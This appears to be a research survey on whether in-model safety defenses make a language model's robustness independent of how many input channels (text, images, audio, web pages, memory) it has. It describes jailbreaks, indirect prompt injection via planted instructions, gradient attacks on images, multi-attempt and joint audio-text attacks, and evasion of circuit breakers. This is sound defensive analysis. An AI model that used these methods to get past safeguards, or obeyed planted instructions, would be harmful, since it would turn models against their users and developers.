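# Do safety defenses inside a model make its robustness independent of the number of input channels?

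## Input channels, internal representations and the two arguments

A large language model is a program that continues text. The first widely used models took only typed text. Current ones often take images and audio too, and the software around them supplies web pages, documents, search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. An input channel is any route by which outside content reaches a model. A modality is a kind of data, such as text, image or audio. Two channels can share a modality; for example, a chat box and a web search both deliver text.

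Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and to put their users' instructions ahead of a stranger's. Attackers look for inputs that get around this training, and researchers disagree about whether adding input channels improves the attackers' chances. Some argue that each new channel gives attackers another way in. Others argue that all channels feed the same internal computation, so a safeguard inside the model protects every channel and their number stops mattering. Judging between these views requires knowing how the model turns an input into an answer.

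### From a typed question to an answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant what a restaurant bill came to and attaches a photo of the receipt. Software splits the typed question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table. The sequence of vectors then goes into a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models.

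A transformer is a stack of layers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, break each layer into two operations. Attention moves information between positions: for each position, the layer computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, and adds a weighted mix of their contents. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately and adds its own result. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the update is

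$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. The vector at a given layer and position is a representation. In our example, the vector at the word "bill" starts out the same as in any other sentence, but after a few layers it also carries information about the words before it.

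The model produces its answer one token at a time. After the last layer, it multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model uses the final position because attention runs only backward, so only that position has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position. In that model, a ten-token question produces 320 vectors, one per layer and position, before the model produces the first word of the answer.

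### How a photo joins the sequence

The receipt needs more preparation. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) describes the usual method, in which software cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a vector, and passes the vectors through a separate network called the vision encoder. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. Because these vectors come from a different network than the language model, and may not even have the length it works with, a connector has to link the two networks. *Prompt the Unseen* (2025) sorts connectors into three families.

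The simplest is a small projection network. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the open model LLaVA, used a single matrix to convert each image vector to the length of a word vector. The converted vectors then join the word vectors in the sequence. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) describes a two-layer network that does this conversion in LLaVA, still with one vector per image square. A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, first merges each group of four neighboring squares, which would cut our 196 vectors to 49.

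Another design puts a narrow bottleneck between the image and the language model. BLIP-2, a 2023 model, has a component called the Q-Former, which holds a fixed number of learned "query" vectors. These vectors gather information from the image through attention, and only they are passed to the language model. *Mordal* (2025) notes that the output is the same size whatever the image's resolution. Someone who controls every pixel of a large photo can still influence the language model only through these few vectors.

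Flamingo (2022) represents the remaining family. It adds cross-attention layers to the language model instead of placing the image in the sequence. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that the text positions draw on the image vectors through these layers while the model generates its answer. This allows close interaction between image and text but requires a lot of computation, and *Prompt the Unseen* reports that recent models, including leading ones, favor projection.

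This choice affects where a safeguard inside the model can detect image content. With a projection network or a query bottleneck, image content passes through every layer of the language model. In a Flamingo-style model, it enters partway through the layers and only at text positions, so a safeguard that reads vectors below the first inserted layer would miss the image.

Audio follows the same general plan. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe multimodal models as an encoder for each added modality, a projection into the language model's space, and the language model itself. For an image $x_I$ and a text with embedding $e_T$ they write

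$$e_I = \mathcal{V}(x_I), \qquad e_{IT} = \mathcal{P}(e_I), \qquad y_T = \mathcal{L}(e_T, e_{IT}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vision encoder, $\mathcal{P}$ the projection and $\mathcal{L}$ the language model that writes the answer $y_T$.

### Text that arrives by other routes

Now suppose the receipt is in yen and the user wants the total in dollars. The model writes a request for an exchange rate, and software outside the model looks it up and adds the result to the model's input as more text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes AI agents as running this loop many times. Retrieval systems similarly find document passages relevant to the question and add them to the input. Stored memory usually works this way too, with software inserting saved notes before the user's message.

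These channels need no encoder or connector because their content goes through the same vocabulary and lookup table as the user's typing. The exceptions are screenshots and scanned pages, which can arrive as images. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that an instruction hidden in an image should not gain authority merely because some component converted it to text.

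NIST traces many weaknesses of language model applications to the fact that data and instructions reach the model mixed together. David C makes the same point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writing that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label a passage as untrusted and train a model to treat it that way, but no mechanism in the transformer enforces the label.

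### Attacks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user turns the model against the user by planting instructions in content the model will read. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and also recognizes a direct form, in which users override the developer's instructions. The direct form overlaps heavily with jailbreaking, so "prompt injection" is best reserved for the indirect form.

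Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a language model, that includes the weights, the numbers set during training, which let the attacker compute how each small change to an input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the wide range in between. Attacks on multimodal models are often gray-box because developers build these models from reusable parts, so an attacker may have a copy of the public vision encoder but know nothing about the language model behind it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities. Thirty-six assumed black-box access and 16 white-box access, with the rest gray-box or mixed. Fifty-eight of the 65 involved images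 or video and only nine involved audio, so what researchers know about "other modalities" is mostly about images and video.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behavior $y$, an attack method $g$ that generates test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and a target model $f$:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big).$$

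Here $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the model's output carries out the behavior and 0 if it does not. If 30 of 200 test inputs succeed, the ASR is 15%. The definition includes the attack method $g$, so a model with a low ASR under one attack may have a much higher ASR under a stronger one.

HarmBench is a public test set with a standard procedure for running it. It has 510 harmful behaviors, of which 400 are text only and 110 pair a request with an image; none involves audio. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses, and found that no attack or defense worked uniformly well. They also found that changing the number of tokens the model writes before scoring could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the scoring methods of earlier papers, so they fixed it at 512. Earlier researchers had chosen their own values, which is a good reason not to compare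 ASR figures from different papers directly.

### The attack-surface premise

In security engineering, a system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can act on it. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) were early to apply this idea to models that accept images, in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. They pointed out that pixels vary almost continuously, so a white-box attacker can nudge thousands of them in whichever direction helps, whereas text allows only whole-token swaps. Searching for a harmful text of the same length in tokens as their harmful image took about 12 times as much computation as the image search.

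They also compared how many different images and texts can fit in the same number of tokens. In MiniGPT-4, one of the open models they attacked, a 224-by-224 pixel image takes up 32 token positions. There are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible images of that size, while 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow at most $10^{128}$ texts.

According to the attack-surface premise, each added channel lowers robustness. The argument is that a new channel lets attackers deliver inputs that the existing channels cannot deliver, or can deliver only with more difficulty, and that some of those inputs make the model behave harmfully. An attacker needs only one input that works and can use any channel to deliver it.

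Qi and colleagues' comparison of the computation each attack needs is better evidence than their count of possible images. That count is huge, but every image has to pass through the same 32 vectors, and a great many images differ only in ways that the encoder discards, so the count doesn't measure how many inputs an attacker could exploit. The argument also works differently for channels that carry text. A user could type any text that a web page contains, so a browsing tool doesn't add to the set of possible texts. But it does let people who previously had no access to the model write part of its input.

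Another reason to expect trouble from new modalities concerns training more than geometry. Jain and colleagues observe that safety training is commonly strongest for text. Chakraborty and colleagues doubt that developers can fix this by collecting more examples, since each new modality multiplies the combinations a safety dataset would have to cover.

### The shared-representation argument

The reply starts from the architecture. If everything a model takes in ends up in one stream of vectors, a defender could guard the stream and leave the entrances alone. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

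1. All channels reach common internal states.
2. Harmful output requires recognizable internal states, whatever input led to them.
3. A defense can cover all such states that attackers can reach.
4. So added channels add no risk.

Two papers from 2024 supply most of the material. Chakraborty and colleagues state premise 1 nearly word for word: "all inputs are ultimately fused into the language space". They used it to motivate textual unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers using only text examples, in the hope that the protection will carry over to images. Premises 2 and 3 come mainly from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). A circuit breaker is a defense that stops a model from using the internal states that lead to harmful output. Its designers justify it on the grounds that the representation behind such an output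 is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". Both groups reported large drops in ASR on images as well as text, but not to zero in every case. Neither group explicitly asserted step 4, which comes from taking their reasoning in its strongest form.

Premise 1 has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, content from every channel passes through the same layers and weights. This follows from the designs described above, with the reservation about where image content enters a Flamingo-style model. On the stronger reading, the same request produces similar vectors however it arrives, so a typed request and a photograph of that request in writing end up close together. The architecture cannot guarantee this similarity. It depends on what the encoder, the connector and the language model learned, so it has to be measured. The argument needs something near the stronger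 reading, because a defense that has learned to respond to certain vectors will not respond to an image that produces different ones.

One version of Premise 2 is true by construction. The model scores the next token by multiplying the final vector $x$ by a fixed matrix. If $w_t$ is the column for token $t$, then $t$ gets the top score exactly when $x \cdot w_t > x \cdot w_s$ for every other token $s$. These inequalities define a region of the vector space, and the region is the same whether the input was typed text, a photo or a web page. This is not enough for a defense, because harmful and harmless answers consist largely of the same tokens. A defender needs a pattern at earlier layers that is present whenever the content is harmful and absent otherwise. Zou and colleagues in effect claim that such a pattern exists and that no attack can succeed without producing it.

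This premise is plausible for jailbreaks, because instructions for a weapon are about weapons no matter how someone obtained them. It is less plausible for prompt injection. Forwarding an email is ordinary for an assistant and harmful only if the instruction came from a stranger's web page, so the defense would have to recognize an internal state that includes where the instruction came from.

Premise 3 makes the approach attractive in practice. The common alternative is to filter inputs, but a filter built for text cannot process pixels or sound, so each modality needs its own. A representation-level defense instead trains, changes or reads the model's internal vectors. Zou and colleagues argue that defenders using their method don't have to anticipate every dangerous input, because the method only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs. They add that a model writes a harmful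 answer over many steps, and an attacker has to keep control through all of them, which gives the defense many chances to interrupt.

The argument's weak point is the word "all", because defenders train on a finite set of examples in a space with thousands of dimensions, and attackers can then respond. In an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against a particular defense, the attacker searches for states that lead to harmful output and that the training examples missed. If such states exist, the conclusion in step 4 no longer follows, because a new channel may be the easiest way to reach them.

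The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Chakraborty and colleagues accept both. They open their paper by saying that new modalities create new attack surfaces, then propose a defense that exploits the common language space. The attack-surface premise is most convincing for a model whose safety training covered little beyond typed requests. The shared-representation argument is about a model with a particular kind of defense added, and its strength depends on how good that defense is.

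Common representations may also help attackers. Jain and colleagues list them among the weaknesses of multimodal models because a single adversarial pattern can work across many prompts and tasks, and sometimes across different models. Premise 1 therefore does not favor the defender by itself. If all channels meet in one place, a good defense there covers every channel, but attackers may be able to exploit a gap there through any of them.

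## What it means for robustness not to depend on the number of channels

The shared-representation argument concludes that added channels add no risk. Two other claims sound much like this one, and someone who calls a model's robustness "independent of its channels" could mean any of the following:

- *Equal rates:* attacks succeed equally often on every channel.
- *No added risk:* opening another channel does not raise the chance that at least one attack succeeds.
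- *Transfer:* a defense lowers the success rate on a new channel without any training data from that channel.

A developer deciding whether to let a model accept audio as well as text needs to know whether the new channel adds risk. Equal rates across channels are easier to measure. Transfer between channels would make a representation-level defense easy to extend. None of these three properties guarantees another.

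### Equal rates, different totals

Suppose a model has five channels (typed text, images, audio, web pages and stored memory) and researchers try the same 100 harmful requests on each. On each channel, two of the 100 get through. The share that gets through on at least one channel depends on how much these pairs overlap. If the same two requests get through everywhere, an attacker who tries all five channels succeeds with 2% of the requests, the same as with one channel. If no request gets through on more than one channel, the attacker succeeds with 10%. If the channels fail independently, the probability that a request is blocked on all five is $0.98^5 = 0.904$, so the attacker succeeds with 9.6%.

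Now replace one of the five with a weak channel that lets through 30 of the 100.

| How failures overlap | Five channels at 2% | Four at 2%, one at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 10% | 38% |
| They are independent | 9.6% | 35.4% |
| They are nested | 2% | 30% |

"Nested" means that every request that gets through on a stronger channel also gets through on the weaker ones. This is the best case for the defender, and the total is still 30%, the weakest channel's own rate. In general, if channel $c$ fails on a share $p_c$ of requests, the total $P$ satisfies

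$$\max_c p_c \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_c p_c\Big).$$

A new channel adds no risk only if every request it lets through already got through somewhere else.

Failures can be far from nested even within one channel. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran three variants of one text attack on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 HarmBench requests. The variants succeeded on 17%, 19% and 24% of requests, and at least one variant succeeded on 48%. The combined rate would have been 24% if the failures were nested and 48.9% if they were independent. Some of the gain probably comes from trying three times, because models choose their words partly at random. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that resending a successful jailbreak worked only about 20% of the time. Running a single variant three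 times would have separated the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of using different variants.

*The Alignment Curse* (2026) reports that text jailbreaks converted to speech do about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better, which suggests that text and audio share weaknesses. But similar success rates do not show that the same requests get through in both modalities, and the total depends on that overlap.

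A model's robustness can be independent of the number of channels and still be low, so a claim of independence means little without the attack success rate. A model that complies with every harmful request in typed text already has a total attack success rate of 100%, and adding or removing images cannot change it. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case. It tested 11 models on 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, ranging from plain text to video with speech, and gave each model a safety score between 0 and 1 on each form. Its consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's 24 safety scores. The most consistent model, Unified-IO2, scored 0.83 on consistency but had the lowest average safety, 0.30. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as consistent, at 0.82, with an average safety of 0.78.

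### The states each channel can reach

The argument for a defense inside the model is about internal states, so it helps to restate the problem in those terms. Let $f_c(x)$ be the internal state that results when input $x$ arrives through channel $c$, meaning the vectors at whichever layer the defense works on. The channel's reachable states are all the states that some input can produce through it:

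$$R_c = \{\, f_c(x) : x \text{ is a possible input to channel } c \,\}.$$

The idea comes from control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines a reachable set for generative models in the same way, except that its set contains measurable outputs instead of internal vectors.

Let $H$ be the set of states that lead to harmful output and $D$ the set of states that the defense blocks. The system is safe if

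$$R_c \cap H \subseteq D \quad \text{for every channel } c.$$

In words, the defense blocks every harmful state that an attacker can reach. A defense could meet this condition by blocking all of $H$. The number of channels would then make no difference, because no channel could reach an unblocked harmful state. Alternatively, it could block only the harmful states that existing channels reach. That is enough until someone adds a channel with a different $R_c$, when the condition has to be checked again. Training on text examples gives evidence about coverage of existing channels, but the shared-representation argument holds only if the defense blocks all of $H$ or already blocks every harmful state that the new channel can reach.

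A defense that blocks everything trivially satisfies the condition. A useful defense must also avoid blocking the states that ordinary requests produce, which limits how large a defender can make $D$.

Two channels' reachable states may overlap in some layers and not in others. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, before the language model's first layer, a linear classifier could tell image vectors from text vectors without error. Whether the image and text vectors move closer together in later layers depends on how the image encoder connects to the language model, according to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026).

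Defenders do not have to worry about every point in the vector space. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so typed text can reach only finitely many states, with gaps between them. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, in which someone with access to the weights adds a vector to the model's internal states, almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. The theorem covers only exact matches. A prompt might still produce a state close enough to cause the same behavior, though the two search methods tested in the paper found no close match.

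Latent adversarial training perturbs internal vectors within a ball of fixed size, which can include states that no channel reaches. Embedding-space attacks, which have reached 100% success against a circuit breaker, can also reach states that typed text cannot. If such an attack succeeds, $D$ does not contain all of $H$, but a user who can only type text may not be able to reach the part of $H$ outside $D$.

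The condition also has to cover inputs that arrive together. An image and a sentence can jointly produce a state that neither produces alone, so five channels give 31 combinations to check. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, attacked four speech models with full access to their weights. Optimizing text and audio together succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as optimizing one of them. Gemma 3N, a small Google model, resisted the text attack almost completely and the audio attack nearly as well, but the joint attack succeeded more often. The combined results of separate text and audio tests would not have shown this.

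In a precedent from image classification, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, considered an attacker who can add noise to an image, rotate and shift it, or combine weaker versions of both. They proved that combining them can do more damage to a simple linear classifier than choosing the more effective of the two for each image, and they found the same effect in trained neural networks.

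### Attempts spread over channels

So far, each request has either got through on a channel or not. In practice, attackers retry, and the number of attempts they can make affects how much a new channel helps them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

The risk added by a second channel can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. In a hypothetical set of harmful requests, half succeed 5% of the time when typed and never as images, and the other half do the reverse. With one attempt per request, an attacker succeeds on 2.5% of requests through either channel, so a test limited to one attempt would show no added risk. With ten attempts, typing alone gives 20.1% and splitting the attempts evenly between the channels gives 22.6%. With 100 attempts, typing alone reaches only 49.7%, because half the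 requests never work when typed, while splitting reaches 92.3%.

The comparison has to keep the total number of attempts fixed. Suppose instead that every request has a 2% chance of success on either channel. Splitting 100 attempts between the channels gives an 86.7% chance of at least one success, the same as typing all 100, so the second channel adds nothing. A tester who allowed 100 attempts on *each* channel would get 98.2% and might attribute the increase to the new channel when it came from the extra attempts.

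Real success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. Hughes and colleagues' attack makes random changes to a request, such as altered capitalization, and resends it until something works. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, one plain attempt succeeded on 0.6% of 159 requests, 100 varied attempts on 41%, and 10,000 on 78%. Prompt injection on a newer model shows the same pattern. According to VentureBeat's account of a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The two settings differ in more than their channels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a channel, but an attacker who could choose between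 them would choose the graphical interface.

These figures also show that a single-attempt average is a poor basis for calculating the success rate over many attempts. If every attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed rate of 78.6% suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others, or that repeated attempts tend to fail together. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to their results and used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate for text at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so running the full budget of attempts is safer than extrapolating to it.

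### Pixels and tokens

The coverage condition depends on whether a channel can reach an unblocked harmful state, not on how hard it is to find an input that does. An unblocked state that only one prompt in a trillion trillion reaches may be harmless in practice until a new channel makes it easy to find. This is the best reason to expect trouble from images even if all channels lead to the same states.

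Qi and colleagues noted that an attacker can change pixels slightly but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the input, a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the objective by roughly $g\cdot\delta$. If each pixel value may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest effect to this approximation is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. A 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, so shifts too small to notice can add up to a large effect. A token swap is often too large a change for the approximation to hold, and the attacker then has to run the model on many candidates to see which one helps. Pixel values are also discrete, usually with 256 brightness levels, so the advantage of images comes from how small the steps are.

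*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) called such attacks "orders of magnitude simpler" on images than on text. The gap narrowed quickly as researchers found better ways to search over tokens, and a few months later *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) described the discreteness of text as "only a temporary roadblock".

Fine control over the input doesn't guarantee fine control over the internal state either. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiments, attacks that changed only the audio were consistently weaker than attacks that changed only the text, although sound is as continuous as pixels are. They suspect that the speech encoder dampens small changes before they reach the language model. Attackers without the weights cannot compute gradients directly, so they lose much of the advantage of a continuous channel. Hughes and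 colleagues' random attack, given 7,200 attempts per request, succeeded on 87% of text requests to GPT-4o and 56% of image requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, its success rate was 10 percentage points higher with audio than with text. The weakest channel depends on the model and the attack, so a defender can't identify it by checking which channels are continuous.

### What a test would have to measure

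To test for equal rates, researchers need to send the same requests through every channel, with the same number of attempts and attacks of comparable quality. They also need to check that the model understood the input, since a model that cannot read a blurry photo will look safe. Pan and colleagues first ask the model to describe each input, then count only the inputs it understood. Some requests are harmful only when an image and a sentence are combined. *CSR-Bench* (2026) provides a control for these by rewriting the combination as a single sentence and comparing the model's behavior on the two versions. Researchers also need enough attempts, because two successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so two channels that both show 2% may have very different true rates.

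To measure the risk a new channel adds, researchers need a record of which requests got through on each channel, not just a success rate for each. They should then give an attacker a fixed total budget and compare the results with the new channel open and closed. The attacker must be free to choose the channel for each request and to combine channels. An average across attacks is not enough, because an attacker will use whichever one works. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, for instance, rate defenses by the share of attacks they handle well enough, so a defense that fails against one attack in ten still scores 0.9.

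The budget can be varied without rerunning everything. If researchers store $M$ attempts on a request and $k$ of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ includes a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this over all requests and warns that the result describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. It suggests checking this by counting the distinct responses the model gave.

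Adding a modality such as audio to a text model usually means training the model further. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training made a model answer requests it had previously refused. Closing the audio channel on the finished model would not reveal this damage, because the weights have already changed. A full test would also include the original text-only model.

To test transfer, researchers have to keep the channel under test out of the defense's training data and measure how often attacks through that channel succeed before and after they add the defense. A low rate afterwards proves little if it was already low. Training a second version of the defense with data from that channel would show how much protection the first version missed. Pan and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ordinary safety training on MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model. Text-only training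 closed 48% of the gap between the model's safety score and a perfect score on text, but only 25% on images of written requests paired with text. Training on image-text examples closed up to 69% of the gap on those images.

The attacks must be strong and varied too. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on kinds of distortion that their defenses had not been trained on, and found that the defenses gave little protection. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against one kind of distortion can increase vulnerability to another, and that whether protection carries over may depend on how large a distortion the tester allows. A defense that appears to carry over from text to images under a weak image attack may therefore fail under a stronger one.

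## Whether images, audio and text reach the same safety signals

The architecture establishes only the weaker reading of premise 1, that all channels pass through the same layers. A photo and a sentence about the same thing could still produce quite different vectors, and even if the vectors are similar, the model might refuse the sentence and answer the photo. Testing the premise therefore requires checking whether the channels share both concepts and a safety response.

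### Features that respond to both text and images

Researchers usually look for shared concepts by breaking vectors into features, which are directions in the vector space that each correspond to something recognizable, such as a place or a kind of mistake. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

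$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i\cdot x + c_i).$$

The weight $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is. Training penalizes both inaccurate sums and activity, so the network learns to describe each vector with only a few features. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model from March 2024. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. It was trained only on text, yet many of its features also responded to images. One feature was active on both written references to the Golden Gate Bridge and photos of it. Some safety-related features also responded to both text and images.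 A feature for security flaws in code responded to pictures of people getting past security measures, and one for software backdoors responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a concealed USB drive.

This is good evidence for premise 1 because the dictionary was trained only on text. Training on both kinds of data might have taught it to pair them, but with text alone, the pairing must come from the model itself. The features also affect what the model writes. With the code-flaw feature held at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a program with a memory bug that it otherwise avoided.

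The match between images and text is incomplete, though. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's vectors, so the remainder may contain information that no feature describes. Templeton and colleagues also found features that were strongly active on many images regardless of their content. To isolate the features specific to a photo of the bridge, they discarded those that were also active on a photo of Taylor Swift. An image vector at this layer therefore seems to contain both a concept shared with text and information that marks it as an image.

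That extra part can defeat a simple defense. Suppose a description produces the vector $h_T$ and a matching photo produces $h_I = h_T + u$, where $u$ is the part that comes from being an image. A monitor raises an alarm when the score $w\cdot h$ exceeds 2. If the description scores 3 and $w\cdot u = 0$, the monitor catches both. If $w\cdot u = -1.5$, the photo scores 1.5 and gets through, although it contains the same concept. A developer who trained the monitor only on text would have had no reason to keep $w\cdot u$ near zero.

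Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compares written descriptions with drawings made of keyboard characters or of drawing code. In models from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5, a feature for eyes in ordinary prose was also active on the eyes of a face drawn in either way. These drawings reached the model as text, so the result doesn't show whether photos would activate the same feature. The feature also depended on context, and was no longer active when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face's outline in the drawing code. Features active on a smile in the input were less useful for changing the model's drawings than features that lead the model to produce the word "smile". Recognizing something and acting on it may therefore depend on different features, and the same could be true of recognizing a danger and refusing.

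### The depth at which images and text meet

A representation-level defense works at particular layers, so it matters how early the shared concepts appear. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected an image encoder to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, by training a single matrix and leaving both networks unchanged. Feature dictionaries that other researchers had trained on the language model's text vectors therefore still fitted it. At every layer, they measured how accurately these dictionaries rebuilt the image vectors and how many features that took. They also had GPT-4o judge whether any of the three most active features matched something in the picture.

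All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. In the earlier layers, the text dictionaries fitted image vectors poorly. If a defender trained a monitor on text and attached it to layer 8, the image vectors it received would be unlike any in its training data. The monitor would be more likely to work at layer 20, but by then the model has done most of its processing.

The depth at which the modalities come together probably differs in other models. Developers usually train the language model on images too, which could bring them together earlier. Venhoff and colleagues left that question to future work. The image responses in Claude 3 Sonnet came from its middle layer, which suggests that some sharing can appear by the halfway point.

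### Recognizing a danger without refusing

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied requests whose text is harmful only when combined with the accompanying image. They call the resulting loss of safety "cross-modal safety drift". In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the danger, but only 53.3% were safe when the danger was in the image.

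To see what went wrong, the researchers read 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In 37% of them, nothing suggested that the model had detected the danger. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous content but did not treat it as a reason for caution. In one case, it corrected the user, saying the object in the photo was a firearm, then answered the question anyway, so the concept had clearly reached the part of the model that generates the answer.

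Xiao and colleagues looked for the same gap inside Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a larger Google model. They paired each of 300 images from a public safety benchmark with two versions of a question, one that named the harmful activity and one that only referred to what the image showed. They then plotted the resulting vectors along two directions, one for general meaning and one for the tendency to refuse. The two versions were close in meaning but far apart in refusal.

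This is close to a direct test of the stronger reading of premise 1. The image and the intent stayed the same and the model represented them similarly, yet only the explicit wording set off the safety response. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so "similar in meaning" here means similar along one chosen direction, and the vectors may differ in ways not visible in the plot.

The researchers also found that, in the layers most closely tied to refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while risky parts of an image received only 3.0% of its attention to the image. These shares are hard to compare because an image usually fills many more positions than a short question, so each part of it tends to get less attention. A more convincing result is that attention to the risky parts rose when the researchers artificially strengthened the model's safety response.

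### Adding the missing signal

That intervention used the difference between two averages. For each layer $\ell$, Xiao and colleagues averaged the vectors from harmful text requests that the model refused and subtracted the average from risky image-text pairs that it answered:

$$v_\ell = \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{harmful text, refused}) - \operatorname{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{risky image-text pair, answered}).$$

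They then added $v_\ell$ to the model's vectors while it processed other inputs. They measured the effect with the score $R = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the total probability that the next token is one typical of a refusal. The score is 0 when $p$ is one half.

Adding the direction raised the refusal score on risky image-text pairs at many layers, so the later layers could turn the signal into a refusal once it was present. At most layers, however, the score also rose on ordinary questions about images, which a useful defense must still answer. The effect was more selective at a few layers, including layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 of Gemma-3-12B, where the score rose much more on risky pairs than on ordinary ones. Adding a general refusal direction had its strongest effect later, starting at layers 19 and 20. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the early direction makes the model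 process the danger, while the later layers carry out the refusal.

They turned this into a defense by picking the most selective layer and adjusting the direction to disturb ordinary answers as little as possible, without changing the model's weights. The table gives the share of responses that were unsafe or reflected a successful attack, before and after the defense.

| Test | Where the harm lies | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
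|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | Image only | 34.1% → 1.5% | 69.4% → 3.0% |
| SIUO | Combination of harmless text and image | 46.7% → 19.8% | 68.9% → 23.4% |
| FigStep | Request written inside the image | 28.6% → 8.2% | 31.8% → 1.0% |
| HoliSafe, risky image | Image only | 92.5% → 64.5% | 96.7% → 64.6% |
| HoliSafe, explicit text | Text only | 33.3% → 8.0% | 52.2% → 16.5% |

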